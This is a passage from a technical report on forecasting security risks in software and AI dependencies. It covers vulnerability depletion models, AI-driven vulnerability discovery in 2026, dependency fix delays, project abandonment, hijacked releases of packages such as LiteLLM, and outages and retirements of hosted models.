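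Rescorla also fitted a curve to all the flaws together. He knew this would exaggerate depletion, because programs released late in the study could not yet have old flaws. Even so, the curve implies that half the flaws took 2.8 years or more to become public, although the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate, but this does not show that the rate was constant. The estimate for FreeBSD alone corresponds to a half-life of about two years, but its standard error is nearly as large as the estimate, so it is consistent with either fast depletion or none.

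In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with better dates, which they got by tracing each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Over 7.5 years they counted 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Of the seven reliability models they tried, only one fitted acceptably. It gave an estimate that 68% of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 42. Depletion was slow, though, as half of the reported original flaws had taken at least 2.6 years to be discovered.

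A falling count could also mean that people had lost interest in old software. That is less likely here, because at least 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged from the first, so anyone examining the current OpenBSD was still mostly reading old code. But Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking, and Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain. This is a concern because *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that at Mozilla the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

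The estimated speed of depletion also depends on the dataset. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) used fewer OpenBSD records and estimated that depletion began earlier and went faster. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and counted 263 vulnerabilities. Subtracting the 140 in the original record leaves 123 over 14.5 years, or about 8 a year compared with 19 before, although the two studies may count slightly differently.

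Shi and colleagues also added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. In both products, the number of known flaws per line of code fell from release to release, but newly written code was not consistently safer than older code had been when it was new. Part of the fall occurs only because people have had less time to find flaws in newer releases, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge for the latest ones.

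Discovery can also speed up as a program ages. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied the time from a version's release to its fourth disclosed vulnerability, and called the period before the first one the honeymoon. InfoconDB's *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2011), the listing for a talk on the study, describes a decade of data on several versions of popular operating systems, server programs and user applications. According to *Security Vulnerabilities of Legacy Code* (2013), the main finding was that attackers are more likely to find vulnerabilities in older and more familiar code. If people need time to learn a program before they can find its flaws, the hazard can rise after release even while the number of flaws shrinks. Rescorla also saw a hint of this and suggested that wider use of a program might expose it to more finders.

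*SoK*, a survey of AI vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports that a 2022 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws in open-source code can survive for years before anyone fixes them. Such long lifetimes show that people find any given flaw slowly, but they don't settle whether searching uses up the vulnerabilities, because slow depletion looks much like no depletion in a short record.

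### A stock of flaws

A simple model can include both searching and new code. Let N be the number of undiscovered flaws, E the search effort, k the yearly rate at which one unit of effort finds any given flaw, and g the number of flaws that new code adds each year. If maintainers promptly fix and disclose every flaw that people find, then

dN/dt = g − kEN

and there are kEN disclosures a year. Solving the equation gives

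N(t) = g/(kE) + [N(0) − g/(kE)] × exp(−kEt)

A yearly rate kE of 5% is a plausible starting point. Lbath and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that when someone privately holds a vulnerability unknown to the vendor, the chance that somebody else finds it within a year is about 5.7%. The table shows the number of flaws found each year, starting from 100 flaws.

| Year | 5% rate, no new flaws | Tenfold effort, no new flaws | Tenfold effort, 5 new flaws a year |
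| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 39 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

With five new flaws a year and ordinary effort, people would find five a year indefinitely. Tenfold effort raises the count eightfold in the first year, but by the tenth year it is nearly back to five. The long-run count equals g, the number of new flaws a year, at any level of effort, because the stock stays level only if people remove flaws as fast as developers add them. The extra effort still makes the software safer, because it cuts the stock from 100 flaws to about 10 and the average time a new flaw goes unfound from 20 years to two.

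This result assumes that people eventually find every flaw, but developers delete or rewrite some code before anyone finds its flaws. If that removes 5% of the remaining flaws each year, people find half of all new flaws with ordinary effort and ten out of eleven with tenfold effort. A lasting tenfold increase in effort would therefore raise the long-run count of disclosures by about 80%, much less than the initial jump.

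Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose 20 of the 100 flaws are easy to find, with a yearly rate of 50%, and the other 80 are hard, with a rate of 1%. If developers add no new flaws, people find about nine in the first year and two in the fifth. About 78 then remain, though an analyst might conclude from the decline that few are left. If a new tool made the hard flaws as easy to find as the others, people would find about 31 in the sixth year. So the decline in OpenBSD is compatible with a later surge in discoveries of old flaws, because searching may have used up only the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time.

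### AI discovery in 2026

According to Gamblin, Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla fixed in version 148, and a newer Anthropic model found the 271 that Mozilla fixed in version 150. A second, equally good search of the same code should find fewer vulnerabilities than the first. Here the second found twelve times as many, so a better model or a larger search must have reached flaws that the first one missed.

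Mozilla published 176 CVEs from January to April 2026, up from 73 in the same months of 2025. The two AI searches alone found 293 flaws, so many of these must share a CVE identifier or have none. The CVE count therefore probably understates the increase in flaws Mozilla fixed.

AI's share of the growth in the whole catalogue is harder to determine. Gamblin put AI-discovered CVEs at less than 1% of the total in early 2026. Lbath and colleagues, who searched both the credits in CVE records and the lists that AI companies and vendors publish, found that 2.4 to 2.8% of records in every quarter of 2026 named an AI system as finder. The two figures cover some of the same months, so they differ because of how each was counted, not because of growth. Lbath and colleagues counted 268 such records in 2025, about 0.6% of that year's total, and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026.

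These shares are lower bounds, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder and people who used AI don't have to mention it. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* attributes the record number of CVEs mainly to the use of AI to search for flaws and to write software. Yet the share naming an AI system stayed flat while the monthly total almost quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Either AI caused nearly all of that growth and the people using it became less likely to credit it, or something else also raised the count, such as the cataloguing campaigns at GitHub and VulnCheck.

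Other evidence does suggest that searching has become more effective:

| Measure in Lbath and colleagues' data | Earlier | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
| Distinct finders credited, January to October | 3,987 in 2025 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits going to first-time finders | 51% in 2025 | 70% |
| Share of records rated high or critical | 46% in 2025 | 56%, July to October |

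Suppliers' records for their own software rose 2.8 times, while records from third parties such as researchers and bounty programmes rose 1.6 times. Suppliers always had access to their code, so better tools are a natural explanation, although suppliers may also have started publishing flaws they once fixed silently. Kaspersky reports that researchers used AI to find a family of Linux kernel flaws called Dirty Frag. The share of reports confirmed varies by project, with the encryption library wolfSSL confirming 97% of those it received in one programme, while curl had confirmed only about 5% in 2025.

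Many of the newly found flaws are old. Among the flaws whose code Lbath and colleagues could date, monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times their 2025 level between July and October 2026. Most of that increase follows the overall rise in records, and the share of old flaws grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. They could date most kernel flaws but only 2 to 3% of the others, so this is weak evidence about ordinary libraries.

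Flaws that have been found remain in the software until someone fixes them. By early November, Anthropic had sent outside maintainers 5,087 reports, either directly or after a firm had reviewed them, and maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws. Some of the rest may be invalid or duplicates, but others will become disclosures later. The number of disclosures could therefore stay high for months after researchers start finding fewer new flaws.

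Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code, while others argue that fixing flaws one at a time will never catch up. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario in which the number of records peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months. They base the decline partly on the OpenBSD results, and it would happen only if flaws are sparse enough to run out. CVE records were still rising in October, with no sign of exhaustion.

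### Forecasting after a sudden change

Change-point detection compares how well one constant rate fits a disclosure record with how well two rates fit it, one before some date and one after. Suppose a serving engine had eight disclosures in two years, an average of one a quarter, and then four in a single quarter. If the rate had not changed, the chance of four or more in a quarter would be only 2%. But a team watching 20 such engines would see at least one of them have four or more disclosures in about a third of quarters, even if no rate had changed.

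Pooling the 20 engines gives a much clearer signal. If the team expects 20 disclosures and sees 40, the probability of seeing at least 40 at the old rate is less than one in 10,000. This assumes that the disclosures are independent, so a single audit covering several engines would weaken the conclusion. Testing a date chosen in advance, such as the release of a new model, is also more reliable than scanning the record for the most striking date.

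Once the disclosure rate has changed, old records bias the estimate of the current rate, but dropping them leaves few events. Suppose a component had four disclosures a year for two years and then a higher rate for the last six months. The table compares an estimate based on the full 2.5 years with one based only on the last six months. Typical error means root-mean-square error.

| New rate per year | Average estimate, full record | Typical error, full record | Typical error, last six months |
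| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The short window is better after a large change and worse after a small one. A compromise is to count the old record at a reduced weight w:

rate = (w × old events + recent events) / (w × old years + recent years)

With eight old events, six recent ones and w = 0.25, the estimate is eight a year. The weight is a judgement about how much the old conditions still apply, and an analyst can choose it by backtesting on many components.

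Refitting a model can still fail if the rate keeps changing. Gamblin's May projection was already far too low by August. It predicted 5,784 CVEs for October, about a third of the 16,949 that Lbath and colleagues counted. Refitting the model more often would have reduced the error, but it would still have lagged behind an accelerating rate.

A model can instead include search effort as a predictor that changes over time. The analyst splits each component's history into months, records the effort in each, and makes the disclosure rate proportional to effortᵇ, as in the previous section. In Lbath and colleagues' data, the number of distinct finders rose 2.6 times while the number of records naming a finder rose 2.1 times, which gives b = ln 2.1 / ln 2.6, or about 0.78. At that value, doubling the finders again would produce about 70% more records. But the data count only people who found something,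 so they have the same weakness as Rescorla's measure of effort.

Such a model also needs some measure of what people have already found and fixed. Without one, it would forecast a permanent rise in discoveries from a tenfold increase in effort. In the first example of the stock model, it would forecast 39 discoveries every year, when the true numbers are 39, 24 and 14.

When forecasters can't tell from the records what will happen next, they can write separate scenarios and give each a probability. Suppose a component's rate has risen from 5 disclosures a year to 15. A forecaster might give a 25% chance that it returns to 5, a 50% chance that it stays at 15 and a 25% chance that it climbs to 40. The average is about 19, but a Poisson forecast with that average would have a 90% range of roughly 12 to 26, which excludes both 5 and 40. A forecast that combines the three full distributions,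 weighted by their probabilities, covers all three scenarios, and the team can change the weights as evidence arrives.

### Data that would distinguish a surge from a lasting rise

The most direct test would be to run the same AI model on the same code at intervals, with the same budget, while maintainers fix what it finds. If flaws are running out, each new one should cost more to find. The Firefox results can't show this because the model changed between searches. Ozment and Schechter suggested in 2006 that the cost of finding a vulnerability might be a better measure of security than the rate of reports. Few finders publish their costs, and even fewer publish searches that found nothing.

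The age of newly disclosed flaws would also help show whether searching is using them up. If AI is depleting a stock of old flaws, those flaws should make up a large share of disclosures at first, then a shrinking share as total disclosures fall. If the total stays high and most flaws come from recent code, developers are probably adding flaws faster than before. The rising share of old flaws in 2026 fits the early stage of depletion, but it doesn't show how many old flaws are left.

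As fewer flaws remain, different people should also find the same ones more often. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public. Under the Lincoln index, more overlap implies fewer flaws left to find. However, people using similar models are likely to find the same flaws even in code that contains many others, so the index would underestimate how many are left.

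The studies of depletion covered operating systems, browsers and server software, not AI packages. A serving engine that is a few years old has had less time to accumulate flaws than the Linux kernel, but its developers add code quickly. According to APNIC's summary of FIRST's June update, many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny, so disclosures in a young package may still rise sharply when researchers first examine it closely. After that, its disclosure rate should depend mainly on how many flaws each new release adds, which an analyst can estimate by tracing each flaw to the release that introduced it.

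## Late fixes, abandoned projects, compromised releases and service outages

After a disclosure, users of a component must still wait for a fixed version to reach them. Components can also fail without a disclosure, because the maintainers leave, an attacker publishes a release in their name, or a provider switches a service off. The same time-to-event methods apply to these failures, but each needs its own definition of the event, clock and censoring rule.

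| Failure | Event | Clock starts | Censored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late fix | First release without the flaw | Introduction, disclosure or first available fix | Software still vulnerable when the data end |
| Abandonment | Last commit before a long silence | First commit | Projects still active |
| Compromised release | Malicious version on the official download site | Start of tracking, then each recovery | Packages with no malicious version yet |
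| Outage | Service stops answering | Last recovery | Services still up |
| Retirement | Provider turns the model off | Launch of the model | Models still on offer |

### How long flaws stay in dependent software

*Original Sin of npm*, the source of the 71-month median from a flaw's first release to its publication, also timed the repairs. It started the clock at the first affected release and treated the 7% of flaws with no fix as censored. The median time to a fix was 59 months. In about 83% of cases the fix was out before the flaw's publication, and the median fix came 19 days before it. (The two long medians are a year apart, but the difference between two medians is not the median difference.)

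Five in six flaws already have a fix at publication, so a forecaster who measures the wait for a fix from that date will find no wait for them. The remaining waits can be long. Of the 17% of flaws that had no fix at publication, about two in five still had none when the data ended, though some of these were probably recent.

These times describe the flawed packages, not the packages that depend on them. Although 93% of the flaws had a fix, 21.6% of the packages in the study had a known vulnerability in their dependency networks. Slow updating by dependent packages probably explains much of this exposure. A few widespread flaws without a fix could also have a large effect, since 23 flaws account for half of the 2.15 million cases.

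Przymus and colleagues traced flaws in Maven libraries to the projects that depend on them. Depth 0 is the flawed library, depth 1 is a project that uses it directly, and so on. Their main measure is the time from the CVE's publication until a project releases a version that no longer depends, directly or indirectly, on an affected version of the library.

| Depth | Median days from CVE to clean release | Mean days from CVE to clean release | Mean days from last affected version to clean release |
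| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 65 | 215 | 146 |
| 1 | 140 | 429 | 93 |
| 5 | 676 | 1,145 | 78 |
| 10 | 1,822 | 2,075 | 59 |

Each extra level adds about six months to the mean. The last column stays low, and Przymus and colleagues conclude that delays accumulate as fixes pass down the chain, and that inefficiency at individual levels is not the main cause. But they tracked only the newest affected version of each project, so the next release is unaffected by definition. The last column therefore measures the time between two releases, much like the grace periods in Budde and colleagues' data, and is weak evidence of how quickly a project reacts.

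At depth 10, the clean release came on average 2,075 days after the CVE but only 59 days after the last affected version. That last affected version must therefore have come out about 2,000 days after the CVE, on average. Projects at this depth were still publishing new versions with a publicly known flaw in their dependency trees more than five years later.

The exact times are uncertain. Przymus and colleagues removed 29% of the package versions because their dates were out of order or the clean release came before the CVE. This excluded some of the fastest updates. They don't explain how they treated projects that never released a clean version, and omitting those would make the waits seem shorter than they were. They also count every project with a vulnerable dependency as exposed, although an earlier study they cite found that 57% of transitive dependencies in Maven were unnecessary.

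Another study they cite, by Düsing and Hermann, found that upgrades of vulnerable dependencies usually happen more than 200 days before the vulnerability is published. This is a reason not to apply the six-month rule to every dependency, although an average over all upgrades can hide long waits at the bottom of deep dependency trees. A team running a Python application can also often upgrade a transitive dependency such as NumPy directly, if the other packages accept the newer version.

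Flexible version requirements make these waits harder to measure. Rahman, Zahan and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages*, give the example of Express, a JavaScript web framework. A 2011 release of Express accepts version 0.0.6 or later of the qs library, so installing that release in 2024 would bring in a qs version from 2024. Subtracting the qs release date from the Express release date gives an update time of minus 4,680 days.

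Rahman and colleagues instead measure how long a package's requirements lead to a vulnerable version even though a fixed one exists. They studied 26.8 million pairs of packages and dependencies in npm, PyPI and Cargo, the package collection for the Rust language. PyPI packages were the fastest to update dependencies in general, but Cargo packages were the fastest to replace vulnerable ones.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that general updating can serve as a proxy for security updating when vulnerability data are scarce. This may work for comparing packages within one collection, but using it to compare collections would have given the wrong answer here. An earlier study by Prana and colleagues, which Przymus and colleagues cite, found that Python projects were slower to upgrade than Java and Ruby projects. It covered only 450 projects and a different set of languages, so the two results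 don't directly conflict, but neither gives a dependable rate for AI packages.

Fix times in source code look much shorter. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, searched code repositories for changes whose descriptions mention a CVE identifier. They measured the time from the CVE's publication or the first such change in any project, whichever was earlier, to the project's last such change. The median was 34 days, and 20% of cases lasted more than 150 days.

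However, this analysis kept only cases that lasted less than a year, about 62,800 of 97,700. If all the others lasted a year or more, as the selection rule implies, about 49% of the full set lasted more than 150 days and the median was close to five months. These figures may be too high, since developers also mention CVEs for reasons other than fixing them, and a late mention lengthens the measured time. They may also be too low, because the data leave out projects that never mentioned the CVE.

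Fixes took longer in projects with more than 1,000 authors (a median of 68 days) than in smaller ones (24 to 28 days). They also took longer for flaws exploitable only locally than for those exploitable over a network. But no feature ranked cases much better than chance. The strongest had a rank association of about 0.10, equivalent to a C-index of 0.55.

How much a late fix matters depends on whether attackers exploit the flaw in the meantime. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited within 30 days. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-8019* (2025) lists a score of 0.00467 for a critical flaw in PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. That is less than half a percent, but higher than the scores of about 63% of vulnerabilities. If the monthly probability stayed the same, the chance of exploitation within a year would be 5.5%, but this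 is only a rough guide because EPSS revises its scores as evidence arrives. The percentile ranks the flaw against others and does not show whether the probabilities are well calibrated. A calibration check should use scores from only one version of EPSS, because a new version can change a flaw's score when the threat has not changed.

### When a project counts as abandoned

A flaw may never be fixed if nobody maintains the component. Robinson and colleagues dated the abandonment of popular Python projects by their last commit, or recorded change to the code. Their study period ran from May 2005 to the start of 2018, but the data continued into 2019. They counted projects with no commits after the study period as abandoned and the rest as censored.

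| Feature | Still active at the end, with the feature | Still active at the end, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one major release | about 65% | under 20% |
| Code on several hosting services | nearly 70% | about 20% |
| More than 20 authors | about 60% | about 20% |

The differences are probably overstated. A project has to survive long enough to attract its twenty-first author, so long-lived projects are more likely to end up in the large group. They are also more likely to publish a major release or appear on a second hosting service. The same bias made Academy Award winners seem to live longer, because they had to live long enough to win.

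Commit frequency is less prone to this bias because it does not simply accumulate with age, and it separated the projects much less clearly. Projects averaging more than one commit a day were abandoned more often in roughly the first four years and less often later. The results for hosting services conflicted, with better survival for projects on GitHub in the survival curves but for those on PyPI and Debian, a Linux distribution, in the Cox regression. Team size is still a plausible predictor, and an earlier study by Samoladas and colleagues found that each added developer raised a project's chance of survival by 15.8%.

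It is also unclear how to define abandonment. Samoladas and colleagues called a project inactive if it had fewer than two commits a month and abandoned after two inactive months. Another common definition is a year without commits, but that is stronger evidence of abandonment for some projects than for others.

| Usual commits per year | Chance that an active project is silent for a year | Chance of abandonment, given a silent year |
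| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.0006% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 60% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% |

The one-year rule would be wrong nearly three times out of four for the project that usually has two commits a year. Small, finished libraries often have this few commits. The opposite error is also possible, because automated tools can keep making commits in a project where nobody reads security reports.

Users need to know whether anyone will fix the next flaw. Xpp3, the parser that mxparser copied, no longer had anyone to do so. Unanswered bug reports, an archived repository or a failure to support new versions of Python would be better warning signs than a fixed number of months without commits. Robinson and colleagues' data also predate most of today's AI packages, so their survival rates are at best a starting point.

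### Abandonment before disclosure

For a company that keeps running a library after its maintainers leave, the forecast depends on whether abandonment and disclosure are related.

Suppose a team follows 100 libraries for two years. In the first year, 10 have a disclosure. At the end of that year, the maintainers of another 30 leave, and the team stops tracking those libraries. Of the 60 that remain, 6 have a disclosure in the second year.

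Treating the 30 abandoned libraries as censored, and abandonment and disclosure as independent, gives a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 1 − (90/100 × 54/60), or 19%. This assumes that 10% of the abandoned libraries would have a disclosure in the second year, like the others. The table compares that assumption with two alternatives.

| Assumption about the abandoned libraries | Their disclosures in year 2 | Total over two years |
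| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody examines them | 0 | 16% |
| Same rate as the others (independence) | 3 | 19% |
| Neglected code has more flaws that people find | 12 | 28% |

The team's records would be identical in all three cases, so no statistical test of those records could distinguish between the assumptions. For a team that replaces abandoned libraries, abandonment is a competing event, and the cumulative incidence of 16% is correct in all three cases.

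The independence assumption causes a larger error for flaws that nobody is left to fix. It gives a forecast of three such disclosures, while the third row has 12. A company that planned its emergency repairs for three would have a quarter of the staff time it needed. The company can correct this by continuing to check advisories for abandoned libraries, which keeps those libraries in the data for as long as it runs them.

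### Hijacked releases of AI packages in 2026

In a hijacked release, the maintainers' download channel delivers an attacker's code. This happened to two releases of LiteLLM, a gateway that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface, in 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI contained code to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. PyPI blocked the releases after about 40 minutes, and the team had worked with PyPI to delete them by 16:00, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*.

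The makers of PyTorch Lightning also confirmed a hijacking. In an advisory reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), they identified versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 as malicious and told users to go back to 2.6.1.

| Package | Malicious releases | Date in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March |
| PyTorch Lightning | 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | 30 April (advisory) |
| MemOS, a memory framework for AI agents | Packages on npm and PyPI | 23 September (report) |
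| LiteLLM | 1.107.0 | By 23 October |

Zanki (2026) reported the MemOS case in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the second attack on LiteLLM in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. The list is incomplete. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes another case, in which the malicious code ran every time Python started.

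Even these few events raise the usual problems of dating and counting. The Lightning advisory is dated 30 April, but GitLab's entry, *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), is dated 7 May and OSV's is dated 29 June. A forecaster using the latest date would place the event 60 days late. Two malicious releases 33 minutes apart are better treated as one event, since both probably depended on the same access. Forecasters should still count a package as at risk after it recovers, since LiteLLM was hijacked a second time.

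The March attack on LiteLLM affected only people who installed it during a 40-minute window, whereas an ordinary flaw may affect everyone who runs a component. An automated system that installed the newest version once a day at a random time had a 2.8% chance (40 of 1,440 minutes) of getting a malicious release. With 20 installations a day at independent random times, the chance was 43%. A system pinned to an older version was not exposed.

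Waiting three days before installing any new release would have avoided the March attack on LiteLLM, but it would also delay security fixes. XStream 1.4.18 came out one day before the flaws it fixed became public, so a three-day wait would have left users exposed to publicly known flaws for two days. A team can shorten the wait for releases that fix a disclosed vulnerability, though attackers could start labeling malicious releases as security fixes.

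Using fixed versions of dependencies doesn't protect every distribution channel in every attack. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and its dependencies, escaped the March attack because the image used fixed versions of those dependencies. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October attackers served malicious packages through Docker as well as PyPI. A forecasting model fitted to the March incident would have treated Docker as safe.

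### Campaigns and self-exciting models

Attackers choose their targets and can use one success to reach the next, whereas a constant hazard assumes that the timing of one hijacking doesn't help predict the next. LiteLLM believes that the March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and reportedly used stolen credentials to get into LiteLLM's publishing process. On the day of the March attack, Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, warned a security mailing list that attackers seemed to be using the Trivy compromise to reach other packages.

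According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and the security company Checkmarx. Google's list also names BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, so counting the names would count one target twice. The October attack also involved stolen access. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) attributes it to a LiteLLM key that nobody had revoked.

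The number of attacks can also depend on the decisions of a few groups. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon linked a surge in attacks on open-source packages to one North Korean group. If such a group changes its targets or its members are arrested, the rate of attacks could change immediately, and forecasters could not predict the change from the packages' histories.

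A Hawkes process, or self-exciting model, lets each event raise the rate of later ones for a while:

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ m × exp(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

The sum runs over past events at times Tᵢ. Each one raises the rate by m, and the increase fades at rate δ. On average, an event directly triggers n = m/δ others, and those can trigger more. If n is below 1, each spontaneous event leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) events in total, including itself, and the long-run rate is λ₀/(1 − n). If n is 1 or more, events in the model multiply without limit.

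In an invented example, a group of AI packages has a base rate λ₀ of 0.3 hijackings a month, with m = 0.4 and δ = 1 per month. The long-run rate is then 0.3/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5 hijackings a month.

| Situation | Chance of a hijacking in the next month |
| --- | --- |
| Constant rate of 0.5, at any time | 39% |
| Hawkes model, long after the last event | 26% |
| Hawkes model, just after one event | 42% |
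| Hawkes model, just after three events together | 65% |

The constant-rate model overpredicts in quiet periods and underpredicts during a campaign, when a team might decide to stop installing new releases. Its average can still be correct, so a backtest that checks only the yearly total would miss the problem.

*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) fitted such models to 2,528 cyber attacks from 2021, taken from Hackmageddon, a public list that one expert compiles from reported incidents. It then extended the models so that vulnerability disclosures could also raise the attack rate.

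| Events that can raise the attack rate | Attacks triggered directly by each attack (n) | Total attacks per spontaneous or disclosure-driven one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past attacks only | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Past attacks and disclosures in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| Past attacks and disclosures in the NVD | 0.36 | 1.6 |

Much of what looked like one attack causing another could therefore be a shared response to new vulnerabilities. In a simulation by Boumezoued and colleagues, the true value of n was 0.71, but the model without outside events estimated 1.04, which would wrongly imply runaway growth. The same mistake is easy to make with hijacked packages. Several attacks in a week may mean that stolen credentials are spreading from one project to the next, or that one group has become active.

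The estimates are uncertain. The upper end of the 95% interval for the effect of a single NVD disclosure is 12 times the lower end. Yearly attacks also doubled between 2018 and 2022, and a rising trend alone makes the counts in neighbouring months similar. This could explain some of the strong correlation (about 0.91) between the number of attacks in one month and the number in the month before, which Boumezoued and colleagues present as a sign of clustering.

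The timing may not apply to software packages either. In the fitted models, the effect of an attack halves in less than half a day. A stolen key stays useful until someone revokes it, so a hijacking could lead to another months later. A model for packages would need a slower decay, and perhaps a lasting increase that ends only when maintainers replace their credentials.

There are far too few hijackings of AI packages to estimate λ₀, m and δ separately, but a team can still apply the idea by hand. When attackers compromise a tool that prepares releases, the team can temporarily raise the forecast for each package known to use that tool, then lower it as the package's maintainers report replacing their keys. News of the Trivy compromise would therefore have been a reason to raise the forecast for LiteLLM before 24 March, even though LiteLLM's own record of hijackings gave no reason to do so.

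### Outages and withdrawals of hosted models

A hosted model alternates between working and not working, so a forecaster needs two distributions, one for the time between outages and one for the time to recovery. Outages still in progress when the data end have censored recovery times. Leaving them out would remove some of the longest outages.

A service's availability is the share of time that it works, calculated by dividing its average working time by the sum of its average working and recovery times. Two hypothetical providers illustrate how much this figure leaves out.

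| | Provider A | Provider B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average working time between outages | 10 days | 60 days |
| Length of each outage | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Availability | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Downtime per year | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Downtime per year, with a backup that takes 30 minutes to start | 18 hours | 3 hours |

The backup removes half of A's downtime but more than 90% of B's. A team therefore needs to know how long the outages last to decide whether a second provider is worth the cost.

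The team also needs to know whether the two providers fail together. If the backup has the same availability and its outages are independent, both services will be down at the same time for about nine minutes a year. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from failures at a cloud company that both use, they will be down together for more than seven hours a year. Months of outages that don't overlap would not rule this out, because the shared failures may be rare and long.

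Providers' public incident histories are a convenient source of dates, but the provider decides what counts as an incident and when it began. A very slow service may be unusable for a support assistant but adequate for a program that processes documents overnight. The best record for a particular application is a log of its own failed and delayed requests, with a threshold for what counts as an outage chosen in advance.

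Attempts to fix vulnerabilities can cause outages too. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the rush could cause technical failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching. A wave of disclosures may therefore lead to more outages, so treating the two as independent would underestimate how often a team has to deal with both in the same week.

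Once a provider has announced a retirement date, the hazard is close to zero until that day, when the model disappears. A constant hazard fitted to past retirements would therefore be too high before the date and too low on it. If a provider reliably gives six months' notice and has announced nothing, the chance of a scheduled retirement in the next 90 days is close to zero, however old the model is.

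Survival analysis is useful for forecasting model retirements beyond the notice period. It measures time from a model's launch and treats models still on offer as censored. But a provider may retire a whole generation of models on one day, so ten retirements can reflect a single decision. A team that moves to another model from the same generation may therefore gain very little time.

A government or court could also order a provider to withdraw a model without the usual notice. Pooling such orders with scheduled retirements would make both forecasts worse, because the two have different causes. With no relevant past cases, the rule of three gives only a loose upper limit on the probability of an order. A team can instead assign a probability to the scenario and work out how long it would take to switch. When choosing a backup, the team should consider where the order might come from, since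 a second provider in the same country might face the same order. A downloaded model file would keep running if a provider shut down its servers, although an order could also restrict its use.

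## What the records show about AI components

Most of the evidence for these forecasting methods comes from operating systems, browsers and ordinary code libraries. AI components have their own records, but the people who count AI vulnerabilities disagree about what to include, and model files barely appear in the usual databases.

### The size of an AI dependency tree

The support assistant from the earlier example has eight components in its simplified dependency tree. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured a more realistic example, a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. They listed the jobs that software does in an AI system, from collecting training data to serving a model, and had a language model propose projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, showed that someone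 used it in production. They then fixed each project at one released version and used the standard package managers to find all its dependencies.

The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. The full dependency tree has 11,508 packages, which add 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. An organisation that chose these projects would also run nearly four lines of dependency code for every line in the projects themselves.

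The true dependency tree is larger, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects, and package managers don't list everything the software needs to run, such as graphics drivers. But few organisations would use all 48 projects. A company that only serves a downloaded model doesn't need training or data collection software, so its tree could be much smaller.

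Much of the dependency tree is ordinary software. General infrastructure, such as tools for packaging programs and monitoring servers, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code and most of the indirect dependencies. A forecaster can apply rates from ordinary software to these packages without assuming anything about AI.

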